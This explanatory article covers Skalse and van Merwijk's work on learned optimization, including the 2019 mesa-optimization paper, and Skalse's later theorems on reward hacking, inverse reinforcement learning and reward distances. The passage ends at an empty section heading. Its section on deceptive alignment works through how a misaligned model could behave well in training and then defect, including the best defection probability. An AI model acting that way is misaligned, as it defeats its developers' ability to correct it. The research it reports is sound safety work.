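# Joar Skalse and Chris van Merwijk on learned optimization and reward hacking

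## The researchers, their institute and the basic terms

Joar Skalse and Chris van Merwijk wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* with three colleagues (Hubinger et al., 2019). They examined what happens when a trained model, such as a neural network, is itself an optimizer, with an objective that may differ from the one its training rewarded. They coined "mesa-optimization" for this situation and "inner alignment" for the task of making the two objectives match. Each man was also at some point a member of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford University. Skalse later turned to the mathematics of reward functions. A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each step an AI system takes. Developers often use one to train a system, but the rule they write down or learn from data is rarely quite what they want. Since 2022,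 Skalse has studied how much data can reveal about a reward function, and when optimizing an imperfect one makes behaviour worse.

### The institute

Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005, with three years of funding, to bring philosophers, mathematicians, computer scientists and economists together to study large questions about humanity's future. It closed on 16 April 2024, some months after Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy announced that it would not renew the remaining staff contracts. In 2011 and 2012, FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey to work on technical AI safety, according to the institute's final report, Anders Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). The institute's *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* (2017) describes this area as computer science techniques for building safer AI systems. FHI researchers studied how to keep a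 powerful system isolated, how to make it indifferent to certain facts and accept correction and interruption, and how to learn human values from human behaviour. Skalse's doctoral work is on the last of these topics.

Sandberg mentions Skalse once, in the caption of a photograph of an AI safety discussion on 20 January 2018. The photograph also shows Vladimir Mikulik, another author of the 2019 paper, and Shahar Avin, whom Sandberg elsewhere places at a Cambridge centre. Since Avin is in it too, the photograph doesn't establish that Skalse was on the institute's staff. Sandberg's report doesn't mention van Merwijk or the 2019 paper, but little can be concluded from this because he warns at the outset that his account is incomplete.

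### Two careers

Van Merwijk was a scholar in the Research Scholars Programme, which the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) launched in 2018 to give early-career researchers two years of salaried time to find their direction. FHI's *Next steps for departing research scholars* lists him among the first ten scholars to leave, with a researcher position in FHI's AI safety team as his next step. The notice gives no year, only "this autumn", but the 2018 launch and two-year contracts suggest 2020.

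If so, he was a research scholar in June 2019, the date on the paper's title page. The Future of Humanity Institute's page *Research Scholars Programme* gives this some support, since it lists the paper among work that scholars co-authored while on the programme, but it does not identify which author was the scholar. Van Merwijk is the only one of the five among the leavers whom FHI named, but two of the ten leavers kept their plans private, and another of the five may be one of them. The notice announces only a plan for his next post, and neither it nor Sandberg's history has a start or end date for the job. The Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring from 2020, so we can't assume that he started it.

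The record for Skalse is fuller, though it has a gap in the same place. He held a scholarship for a DPhil, Oxford's name for a doctorate. In his thesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse (2025) thanks FHI for the funding, and Oxford's archive entry for the thesis lists the funder as the institute's DPhil Scholars Programme, which was also created in 2018. On his forum profile, under the name logical lunatic, he describes himself as a DPhil Scholar at FHI and explains that his name sounds like "YOO-ar SKULL-se". His supervisor was Alessandro Abate, a professor in the computer science department. The University of Oxford Department of Computer Science's *Joar Skalse* page gives his leaving date as 5 May 2025, more than a year after FHI closed, so he finished the doctorate after the institute was gone.

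He then ran Deducto, a startup he had co-founded, in 2025 and 2026. According to King's College London's *Joar Skalse* page, he is now a postdoctoral researcher in technical AI safety and was a member of FHI during his doctorate. None of these sources gives a start date for the doctorate, so it is undocumented whether Skalse had any formal tie to FHI when he worked on the 2019 paper.

Skalse and van Merwijk do not seem to have published together after that paper. In his thesis, Skalse thanks van Merwijk for conversations about research, in a separate list from his collaborators. The theorems come from Skalse's work.

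### Who proved what

Most of Skalse's papers have several authors, and you can't tell from the bylines who did which proof. The statement of originality at the front of his thesis largely clarifies this for five papers: *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023), *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), *STARC* (2024, on a way to measure the distance between two reward functions), and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). Skalse declares that everything the thesis takes from these papers is his own work, and that he left out the material his co-authors were responsible for.

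Skalse states that he proved every theorem in the thesis alone, except for some results from the *Invariance* paper. He and Matthew Farrugia-Roberts worked out those proofs together, "in such a way that neither of us can be given sole credit". The shared results are Propositions 29 to 32, Lemmas 67 to 71, Proposition 72 and Theorems 73 to 75 of the thesis. They cover how certain changes to a reward function affect the quantities computed from it, and which changes leave behaviour unchanged.

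Skalse's thesis only partly settles who contributed what on reward hacking, where a system scores well on its reward while doing worse at what people wanted. In Section 1.3, he traces Section 4.3 back to the 2022 paper. Section 4.3 contains one definition and one theorem, both his. By the definition, two reward functions are "unhackable" if no change of behaviour raises the score on one and lowers it on the other. The theorem is that, outside trivial cases, this happens only when the two rank all behaviours identically. Its proof relies indirectly on Proposition 29, one of the results he shares with Farrugia-Roberts. The 2022 paper's results for finite sets of behaviours are not in the thesis, and Skalse does not attribute them to anyone in Section 1.3.

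This is Skalse's own account, but he gave it formally to the university that awarded the degree. It does not cover the papers he lists as "other relevant publications", which include *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

### A world with two states

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains a system, called the agent, with rewards. Its standard model is the Markov decision process, which has six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions lead from one state to the next, a probability distribution over starting states, a reward function R, and a discount γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Skalse assumes that the sets of states and actions are finite and that the agent can reach every state.

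In a simple example, a delivery cart has two states, A (the warehouse) and B (the shop). In each state it can stay or move to the other. Moving from A to B delivers a load and gives a reward of 1, and every other action gives 0. The cart starts in A, and the discount factor is 0.9, so a reward is multiplied by 1 at the first step, 0.9 at the second, 0.81 at the third, and so on.

A *policy* is a rule for which action, or which probabilities of actions, the agent takes in each state. "Always move" is a policy. So is "leave A, then toss a coin at every step in B". The *expected return* of a policy π, written J(π), is the average total of its discounted rewards:

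J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the second, and E is the average over any randomness. A cart that never leaves A has a return of 0, and one that moves to B and stays there collects a single reward, for a return of 1. A cart that alternates between the two forever collects a reward at every other step, so its return is 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, which is 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26.

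A reward function's *policy ordering* ranks all policies by expected return. Here, alternating ranks first, settling in B ranks well below it, and never leaving A ranks last. Many different reward functions share this ordering. Doubling every reward doubles every return, and adding 1 to the reward of every step adds exactly 10 to every return, because the discounted weights 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … sum to 10. Neither change affects the ranking. Because the ordering includes all policies, two reward functions can agree on the best policy and still have different orderings.

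Most of the proofs also rely on a policy's *visit counts*, which record how often, with discounting, the policy takes each action in each state. Skalse uses the technical name "occupancy measure" and counts transitions from state to state, which is equivalent in this world. The last column of the table is for a second reward function, discussed below.

| Policy | A to B | B to A | Stay in A | Stay in B | Return | Return under "1 per step ending in B" |
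|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate | 5.26 | 4.74 | 0 | 0 | 5.26 | 5.26 |
| Leave A, toss a coin in B | 3.79 | 3.10 | 0 | 3.10 | 3.79 | 6.90 |
| Leave A, settle in B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Never leave A | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four counts in each row sum to 10, up to rounding. The return is the sum of each count times the reward for that action. Only the move from A to B has a nonzero reward, so the return equals the count in the first column.

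So expected return is linear in the visit counts, though not in the policy's probabilities. The coin-tossing cart's behavior in B is halfway between alternating and settling, yet its return is 3.79, well above the midpoint of 3.13. This is why Skalse works with counts. Getting from the policy to the counts is awkward but doesn't involve the reward, and getting from the counts to the return takes only multiplication and addition, so questions about comparing reward functions become questions of geometry. The counts do leave out some information about the policy, since a cart that never leaves A has the same counts whatever it would have done in B.

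### Proxy rewards

Suppose the cart's owner wants deliveries but has only a sensor at the shop door, so the owner gives a reward of 1 for every step that ends with the cart in B. The *true reward* captures what the owner wants, which is deliveries. The *proxy reward* is the imperfect substitute that training optimizes, which here is the sensor reading.

Training a cart that never leaves A to settle in B raises the proxy return from 0 to 10 and the true return from 0 to 1. But if the cart already alternates, training it on the same proxy moves it down the table, through coin-tossing to settling, and the proxy return rises from 5.26 to 10 while the true return falls from 5.26 to 1. Among policies that always leave A at once, the proxy return rises at a constant rate of about 1.11 for each discounted delivery lost.

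Two reward functions like these form a *hackable pair*, meaning some change of policy raises return under one and lowers it under the other. Whether the proxy does damage depends on where the cart starts. A developer who tests only on carts that never leave the warehouse would see the two returns rise together and might conclude the sensor is fine.

### Working backwards from behaviour

The owner could also try to learn the reward from a good driver instead of writing it down. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. This requires a *behavioural model*, which is an assumption about how the driver's reward produces the driver's actions. The simplest assumption is that the driver acts optimally.

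If the driver alternates between A and B forever, a reward of 1 for each move from A to B explains the behaviour. So does a reward of 1 for each move from B to A, as if the job were to bring empty crates back. Always moving is the only optimal policy under either reward, so watching for another year would add nothing. This is called *partial identifiability*, meaning that several reward functions fit the data equally well, however much data there is. The two rewards also order policies differently. If deliveries count, settling in B is better than never leaving A, but if returned crates count, both policies earn 0. An owner who wants to know which of those two policies is less bad cannot find out by watching this driver.

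The same two rewards can lead to different behaviour under another common assumption, *Boltzmann rationality*, on which the driver picks better actions more often but not always. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the best return available after taking that action and β sets how strongly the driver favours good actions over bad ones. With β = 1 and a reward for deliveries, the driver moves 62.9% of the time in A and 61.6% of the time in B. With a reward for returned crates, the two figures swap. An observer could therefore tell the two rewards apart by watching a driver who makes mistakes, but not by watching a perfect one, though it would take thousands of observations to detect a gap that small.

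In the third standard model, maximal causal entropy, the driver maximizes return plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. All three models are crude approximations of real people, and Skalse assumes that any model an IRL method uses will be wrong to some degree. Some errors are harmless. For example, if the owner assumes β = 1 for a driver whose β is 2, a reward twice the true one will fit the data, and doubling a reward doesn't change the policy ordering.

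## 2018–2019: the paper on models that become optimizers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, used to run a summer fellows programme for people trying out AI safety research. On 10 July 2018, it gave attendees a day to write posts for the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss such work. Pace (2019) collected the 28 posts in *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018*. Skalse attended, since he wrote one of them, "Two agents can have the same source code and optimise different utility functions".

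The paper very probably began at the same programme. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment*, Hubinger recalls hearing people there talk about "optimization daemons", an older name for the worry that training a model on one objective might produce a model that pursues another. He and some other participants studied the problem and wrote the paper. He gives no year or names, but in another interview he mentions Mikulik, and the interviewer remembers that they were writing the paper in 2018, just after the programme. Whether van Merwijk attended is undocumented.

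The authors posted the preprint on 5 June 2019 and also published it as a sequence of five forum posts. A note on the title page marks Hubinger, van Merwijk, Mikulik and Skalse as equal contributors, listed alphabetically. Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, is listed last and isn't included in the note. Hubinger gave the interviews, and one reviewer admitted that he tended to describe the paper as mainly Hubinger's work, though Hubinger repeatedly told him that everyone had participated equally. The paper has no breakdown of who wrote what. A small clue is that it cites a forthcoming manuscript by van Merwijk, "Development of AI agents as a principal-agent problem", for the equation relating the two objectives.

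### Two optimizers, two objectives

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of options, such as plans or actions, for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Behaviour alone does not make a system an optimizer. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but runs no search, so the optimizer is the person who designed the cap, not the cap itself.

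Training a neural network is a search too. Usually the method is gradient descent, which adjusts the network's parameters in small steps to improve its score. The authors call this process the base optimizer and its criterion the *base objective*. If the resulting network also runs a search, it is a *mesa-optimizer*, and the criterion in its own search is the *mesa-objective*. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta".) Programmers choose the base objective, but they do not choose the mesa-objective. If the network finds the best policy for its mesa-objective, the relationship is:

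θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and π_θ for the policy they produce. The mesa-objective appears only in the second line. Training scores only the policy, so two networks with different mesa-objectives get the same score if they behave the same way in training.

*Outer alignment* means matching the base objective to what the designers want. It fails if the cart's owner wants deliveries but rewards a sensor reading. *Inner alignment* means matching the mesa-objective to the base objective. It fails if the owner rewards deliveries but gets a cart that plans its routes to maximize door crossings.

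The authors also define a *behavioural objective*, the one a system appears to pursue, as whatever "perfect" inverse reinforcement learning would recover from its behaviour. This definition is problematic because inverse reinforcement learning often can't identify a single objective.

### The red doors

Suppose developers train an agent to navigate mazes, with a reward of 1 for reaching a door. In every training maze, the door happens to be red. They then move the agent to mazes where the doors are blue and some other objects are red.

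| What the agent does | Score for "reach a door" | Score for "reach something red" |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the red door in a training maze | 1 | 1 |
| Reaches the blue door in a new maze | 1 | 0 |
| Reaches a red object in a new maze | 0 | 1 |

In the new mazes, an agent that learned the first objective goes to the blue door, and the authors call it robustly aligned. An agent that learned the second navigates just as skilfully to the red object, and they call it *pseudo-aligned*, meaning that its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not everywhere. The agent might also get lost, which would be an ordinary failure of capability.

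More training mazes with red doors would not help distinguish these two objectives. This is another example of partial identifiability, like the driver whose reward the cart's owner could not infer. One maze with a blue door would separate the two, but there are many other candidate objectives. If simpler objectives are easier for training to find, developers need cases that distinguish the right objective from every simpler one. There are about a million bit strings shorter than 20 bits, and the number doubles with each extra bit.

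Training may not produce a model that pursues the intended goal, even when the data is enough to identify that goal. In another of the paper's examples, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward is for the lamp being lit. The delay makes it possible to tell that the reward comes from the lamp and not the button. But a model that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes lamplight both press the button as often as they can, so training doesn't favor either.

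### When training would favour search

Why would training produce a model that searches at all? Rules are enough for tic-tac-toe. The authors' main argument is that rules become expensive when situations vary a lot, and they give a small model of the trade-off. Training has P bits of optimization power to spend on N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Building a model that can do x bits of search for itself costs f(x), and whatever is left goes into ready-made habits, spread over all N situations. Training then picks the x that maximizes

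(P − f(x))/N + x

The best x is where f′(x), the amount of P needed for one more bit of search, equals N. Suppose P = 100 and f(x) = x², a function chosen only for illustration. With two kinds of situation, the best x is 1, and habits provide 49.5 of the 50.5 bits available in each. With ten kinds, the best x is 5 and habits provide 7.5 bits. With twenty, the best x is 10 and training uses all of P on search.

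The result depends on assuming that habits don't transfer between situations and that the cost of building a searcher doesn't depend on N. The authors call it a toy model with "many questionable simplifying assumptions". It indicates the direction of the effect but doesn't estimate where real systems fall.

They expect several other factors to favour search too. A general maze-solving procedure takes less space to write down than a list of every turn in one long maze, so a bias towards simple models favours search. Larger networks and networks with memory have more room for it. Predicting people may require a model to represent how people pursue goals, and the model could reuse that machinery in its own search. But gradient descent improves a network gradually, so it may never reach a search procedure that helps only once most of its parts are in place.

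Penalizing slow computation discourages search, but it can also push models that do search toward a convenient proxy, because pursuing one takes less time than working out what serves the base objective. The paper compares this to human evolution: a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to figure out that stubbing its toe would hinder that goal.

### How a wrong objective can pass training

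The paper describes three main ways for a mesa-optimizer to be pseudo-aligned, mostly with cleaning robots.

In *proxy alignment*, the robot pursues something that correlates with cleanliness in training. A robot that maximizes the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor will scatter the dust and sweep again if it gets the chance. One that maximizes the dust in its vacuum cleaner does well until it finds a potted plant and vacuums up the soil.

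In *approximate alignment*, the network can't represent the base objective exactly, so it ends up with a similar one. In *suboptimality alignment*, a mistake makes a misaligned system behave well. For example, a robot might have the objective of minimizing the amount of stuff in existence and wrongly represent the dirt it removes as destroyed. It would clean well only until its model of the world improved, so a developer can't assume that a more capable version of a well-behaved system will also behave well.

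### Deceptive alignment

The case that worried the authors most is *deceptive alignment*, in which a misaligned model behaves well in training so that training does not change its objective. They give three necessary conditions:

1. The model's objective extends across parameter updates, so that what happens after the next update matters to it. Otherwise it has nothing to gain by protecting its objective.
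2. The model can represent the fact that training selects it for a particular base objective, and has some idea of what that objective is.
3. The model expects the threat of modification to end eventually, because training stops or because of something it does itself.

Their example is a robot on a three-by-three grid. The base objective is to reach corner A, but the robot's objective is to reach corner B as often as possible over five episodes. The first two episodes are training. If the robot goes to B in either of them, training permanently changes its objective to A. Going to B in the first episode therefore gives one visit to B, while going to A in both training episodes and then to B gives three.

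A natural remedy is to keep the robot from telling training and deployment apart. Suppose it goes to B with probability p in every episode. It gets one visit if it goes there during training, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)², and otherwise an average of 3p visits afterwards:

1 − (1 − p)² + 3p(1 − p)²

This is highest at p = 5/9, or about 0.56, where the expected number of visits is 1.13. (The paper puts the best probability at about 0.61, without showing the calculation, but that gives almost the same expected number of visits.) So hiding the boundary removes nearly all the benefit of waiting, because deployment is short here. With 300 deployment episodes instead of three, the best policy averages about 45 visits, compared with one for a robot that always goes to B.

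It is harder to say whether training would produce such a model. The authors note that many more objectives fit the training data than are robustly aligned, and that once a model behaves well for instrumental reasons, training has little left to correct. A model may also learn about the base objective from its inputs faster than gradient descent can change the model's own objective. However, looking for chances to defect takes computation that an aligned model could use for the task. The authors call their analysis speculative.

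The first condition seems the weakest part of the argument, because the paper does not make clear why a model's objective would extend across updates. A reviewer who found the paper persuasive overall made the same complaint. The authors' best suggestion is that some tasks require planning across episodes.

### Skalse's "Two senses"

On 21 August 2019, eleven weeks after the preprint, Skalse published *Two senses of "optimizer"*, a short post on the preprint's central term. He distinguishes systems that solve a computational optimization problem, which he calls optimizer_1, from systems that push their environment in some direction, which he calls optimizer_2.

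A system can be an optimizer_1 without being an optimizer_2, and vice versa. A linear program solver is an optimizer_1 because it searches for the best solution to a set of linear equations and inequalities, but if it were connected to a robot's motors, there would be no reason to expect its output to steer the world toward any particular outcome. A simple reinforcement learning agent that looks up each action in a table is an optimizer_2 because it systematically changes its surroundings, but it isn't an optimizer_1 because it runs no search while acting.

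In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argues that software that searches hard enough for a solution might come up with a plan to acquire more computers and stop people from interfering. Skalse objected that this argument leaves out how a powerful internal search becomes a system that acts on the world.

His distinction is also relevant to the 2019 paper, which defines optimizers by internal search but is mostly concerned with their effects on the world. Skalse wrote that the authors knew of the distinction while working on the paper, and that he wasn't sure who first pointed it out.

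One commenter pointed out in reply that although a solver may not turn itself into an agent, gradient descent can do it from outside, so an optimizer_1 early in training could be an optimizer_2 later. The commenter thought that pseudo-alignment requires only the first kind and that deceptive alignment probably requires the second. It seems right to separate the two risks, because a route planner can have the wrong objective without any stake in its own future.

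Another commenter rejected the distinction altogether, arguing that every optimizer_1 is already an optimizer_2 because every solver runs on a physical machine and changes its surroundings. Skalse answered that one can look at it that way, but that this view is often misleading and people should check in each case how far the distinction breaks down. Skalse's position is stronger, because a computer that heats the room while solving equations does not select its outputs for their effect on the room's temperature.

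A related forum post, *Selection vs Control*, also questions the 2019 paper's definition, which covers only selection (comparing many options before settling on one) and not control (steering a single course of events as it unfolds). The post describes this choice as not "obviously right".

### Do trained networks contain a search?

Most criticism of the paper has concerned this definition. A trained network is a huge collection of numbers, and no part of it necessarily corresponds to a list of options or a stored objective. Humans, the paper's main example of mesa-optimizers, may not meet the definition either, since no known part of the brain holds an objective that the rest maximizes.

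Critics also point out that a network can learn the wrong goal without any search. One small network, trained in a game with keys and chests, learned to head for the nearest key. The red-door agent could also work without search, by turning towards whatever is red.

Hubinger defended the definition in an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP (2021). Filan suggested that behaviour should be easier to predict than internal structure, because gradient descent selects for behaviour. Hubinger agreed that it mostly does, but said this is the problem, because a model with an internal objective and a model with a set of habits can behave identically in training and differently afterwards. He argued that to predict which one training will produce, researchers need to know which is simpler or easier to reach, and so need to describe the models' internal structure.

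This is a good argument for looking inside models, but it doesn't show that researchers will find explicit search and a stored objective there. The authors concede much of this in a footnote, where they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent objectives that worry them.

A critic pointed out that a planner with a faulty model of the world may not achieve its own objective in a new environment. On the forum, one of the authors accepted this and gave a more modest defence: if we know a system uses an internal evaluation to make decisions, we at least know which part to examine when its behaviour changes.

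The objection mainly affects the paper's predictions about when mesa-optimizers appear, which depend heavily on the definition because they compare the resources needed for search with those needed for habits. The maze example doesn't depend on the definition, and neither do the conditions for deceptive alignment, which could apply to any system with a lasting aim and some knowledge of its training, however it represents them.

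The paper's vocabulary spread mostly outside journals. One reviewer counted 8 citations on Google Scholar but 62 later Alignment Forum posts that linked to the paper. It was also the main source for Astral Codex Ten's popular explainer *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (April 2022). One critic nominated the paper for a forum review but complained that people now answered unrelated advances with "but what about mesa optimization". Another reviewer noted that the paper offered no experimental evidence.

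### Evidence of planning from 2025

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues reported some evidence of planning in a network trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. The network had no built-in planner. The researchers found representations of where the agent would later move and push boxes, and when they altered these, the agent's behaviour changed to match. The plans seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, much like a known search method.

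This is close to what "Risks from Learned Optimization" predicted for varied puzzles, and it counters the claim that ordinary training can't produce planning. It is weaker evidence that the model meets the paper's full definition of an optimizer, because the researchers decoded plans but not a separate objective used to score them.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported a simpler kind of planning in a language model. Before Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, it had represented possible words for the end of that line. When the researchers suppressed one of those representations, the model wrote a line with a different ending. So a model trained to predict text can work towards a later target, but choosing a rhyme in advance is far from having a lasting objective of its own.

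## 2022–2025: how much data can reveal about a reward function

The 2019 paper defined a system's behavioural objective in terms of "perfect" inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). A commenter on the forum version objected that this was far from a formal definition, asking whether perfect IRL would assume that the system acts optimally or allow for biases, and how it would break ties between reward functions that fit the data equally well. Skalse may not have had the comment in mind, but his later theorems are relevant to both questions. They describe which reward functions tie and how a wrong model of the system's behaviour affects the inferred reward.

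Researchers already knew about these ties. In a long article that combines four of the papers below, Skalse and Abate note that Ng and Russell, who formally introduced the IRL problem in 2000, had worked out the ambiguity for optimal behaviour when rewards depend only on the current state. Others had covered a few more cases.

### Changes that leave the data alone

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) treat a data source as a function that takes in a reward function and outputs data, such as a policy or a set of comparisons. With unlimited data, a sensible learner ends up with some reward function that would have produced the same data as the true one. So for each source, they work out which changes to the reward function leave the output unchanged.

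One such change is *potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. It assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step. Here is the delivery cart's reward after shaping with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 5:

| Step | Delivery reward | Added by shaping | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 5.5 |
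| B to A | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 | −5 |
| Stay in B | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This looks like a very different job, but the returns are the same. A cart that settles in B earns 5.5 and then loses 0.5 at every later step. The discounted weights of those later steps sum to 9, so its return is 5.5 − 4.5 = 1, as before. A cart that alternates earns 5.5 and then loses 5, which discounting reduces to 4.5. It still nets 1 per round trip, for a return of about 5.26. Along any route the added terms cancel, apart from the potential of the starting state, which comes off the return whatever the cart does. (Adding 1 to the reward for every step, as in the earlier example, is shaping with a potential of −10 everywhere.)

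Shaping also lowers the value of every action in a given state by the same amount. A Boltzmann-rational driver chooses according to the gaps between those values, so the driver's behavior does not change.

The other important change, which Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution, applies when chance helps decide the next state (S′). It shifts reward between the possible next states while keeping the average the same. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. Changing the rewards for the two outcomes from 2 and 0 to 1 and 1 keeps the average at 1. Expected return depends only on that average, so no policy's expected return changes.

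The table gives their main results. A trajectory is a complete run of states and actions, and a fragment is a finite stretch of one. In a noisy comparison, a person usually picks the option with the higher return but makes more mistakes when the two returns are close. The table leaves out changes to the rewards for steps that can never happen.

| Data, in unlimited supply | Changes to the reward that the data cannot detect |
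|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state |
| Boltzmann-rational or maximal causal entropy behaviour | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | None |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Multiplying by a positive constant, and in some environments more |

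Comparing fragments is very informative because it can isolate a single step. Under the plain delivery reward, moving from B to A and staying in B are both worth 0, so a noisy judge picks each half the time. Under the shaped reward, moving is worth −5 and staying is worth −0.5, so with β = 1 the judge picks staying 98.9% of the time.

Oddly, noisy comparisons reveal more than noiseless ones. A judge who never errs always prefers a delivery to no delivery, whether it is worth 1 or 2, but a judge with β = 1 prefers it 73% of the time if it is worth 1 and 88% if it is worth 2, so the error rate reveals the size of the reward. This depends on people's mistakes following the assumed formula exactly. Skalse and colleagues warn that many other kinds of noise wouldn't reveal the reward's size in this way.

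### Ranking the sources

These results provide a way to rank data sources. One source is at least as informative as another if every pair of reward functions it fails to distinguish is also indistinguishable using the other. A developer can use the same test to check whether the data is good enough for a purpose, which requires all the reward functions that fit the data to lead to the same result.

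Optimal behaviour ranks near the bottom because so many reward functions share the same optimal actions. For the same reason, almost every data source they study is enough to find an optimal policy, provided the environment stays the same.

Noiseless comparisons are the exception. In a one-step task, a safe action might be worth 1 while a gamble pays 3 or 0 with equal probability. The gamble is better because it averages 1.5. If the prize were 1.5 instead of 3, the gamble would average 0.75 and the safe action would be better. A noiseless judge ranks the outcomes in the same order in both cases, so the comparisons can't show which action is better.

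Some data sources can't be ranked against each other because each detects changes in the reward function that the other misses. Combining them reduces the ambiguity about the reward function. In a fixed environment, though, most sources miss similar changes, and the authors think data from several environments would help more.

### When ambiguity does harm

In the earlier example of an action with two equally likely outcomes, a learner might settle on rewards of 2 and 0 when both true rewards are 1. The error is harmless until someone changes the environment so that the action always leads to the second state. Under the learned reward, the action is then worth 0, but its true value is 1.

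Skalse and colleagues prove a much stronger version. Wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones, you can choose any average values for the actions, and some reward that fits the old data perfectly will produce them. This is true even if the difference is tiny. If the second state's probability rises from 50% to 51%, rewards of 5,051 for the first state and −5,049 for the second average 1 in the old environment but −100 in the new one.

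The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because a learner biased towards small or simple rewards would never choose 5,051 and −5,049. The theorem rules out a guarantee based on the data alone, but in practice the learner's other biases would exclude many of the rewards that the data allows. The theorem also relies on letting rewards depend on the next state. If they depend only on the current state and action, redistribution alone cannot change them.

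### Which wrong assumptions are safe

The results so far assume that the learner's behavioural model is correct. Skalse and Abate (2022) drop that assumption in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They suppose that a person follows one model while the algorithm assumes another, and ask when the learned reward will still be good enough by each of two standards. The weaker standard requires the learned reward to have the same optimal policies as the true one. The stronger requires it to order all policies the same way, which they prove happens exactly when the two rewards differ by potential shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive constant.

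| Model the algorithm assumes | Optimal policies come out right if | Policy ordering comes out right if |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | The model is exactly right | Never guaranteed, even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann rationality | The person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | The only error is in β |
| Maximal causal entropy | The errors fall in a class with no simple description | The only error is in the weight on unpredictability |

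The optimality model is fragile because it assumes that people never make mistakes. If a driver who nearly always moves stays put once in a thousand steps, an algorithm that uses this model must conclude that staying is just as good as moving. An algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality instead can be quite wrong about how people err and still find the optimal policies, as long as people choose the best action more often than any other.

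None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate found the sensitivity to the discount factor surprising, since researchers often choose it somewhat arbitrarily and it is hard to work out afterwards which one a person used. They expected that a nearly correct discount factor would "presumably" give a nearly correct reward, but they couldn't check this because their framework only classed two rewards as equivalent or not.

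Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that a learner can't also infer the behavioural model from behaviour alone by looking for the simplest combination of reward and model, because degenerate combinations fit the behaviour too.

### A distance between rewards

To measure how wrong a learned reward is, researchers need a distance between reward functions. Subtracting one function's values from the other's doesn't work, because doubling a reward can change its values a lot without changing how it ranks policies. A reward with tiny values is also close to its own negative, which ranks policies in the opposite order.

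Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, solve this by standardizing the rewards before comparing them. STARC is a family of measures, and one of them works as follows:

1. Use potential shaping and redistribution to make the reward function as small as possible, measured by the square root of its summed squares.
2. Rescale the result to length 1.
3. Take half the straight-line distance between the two standardized rewards.

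The distance is 0 when two rewards order all policies the same way and 1 when they order them the opposite way. The table shows the method applied to three rewards for the delivery cart. The middle columns show each reward after the first step.

| Reward | Stay in A | A to B | B to A | Stay in B | Distance from deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries, plain or shaped | −0.28 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.22 | 0 |
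| Returned crates | −0.22 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.28 | 0.07 |
| Sensor at B | −0.52 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

Once standardized, the rewards for deliveries and returned crates both amount to a reward for moving, while the sensor reading amounts to a reward for being in B. An owner who watches a perfect driver can't tell whether the reward is for deliveries or returned crates, but the distance shows that confusing the two is a small mistake and using the sensor reading is a large one.

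Skalse and colleagues proved that a small STARC distance between two reward functions is necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss when one replaces the other. They also tested STARC on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. Its correlation with the actual loss was 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD, two earlier measures.

The measure is harder to use outside small, finite worlds. In Reacher, a simulated task with continuous states, the researchers had to estimate distances from samples. They estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward and its shaped version, when the true distance is 0. The estimates still ranked the tested rewards in the expected order.

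### Small errors in the model, large errors in the reward

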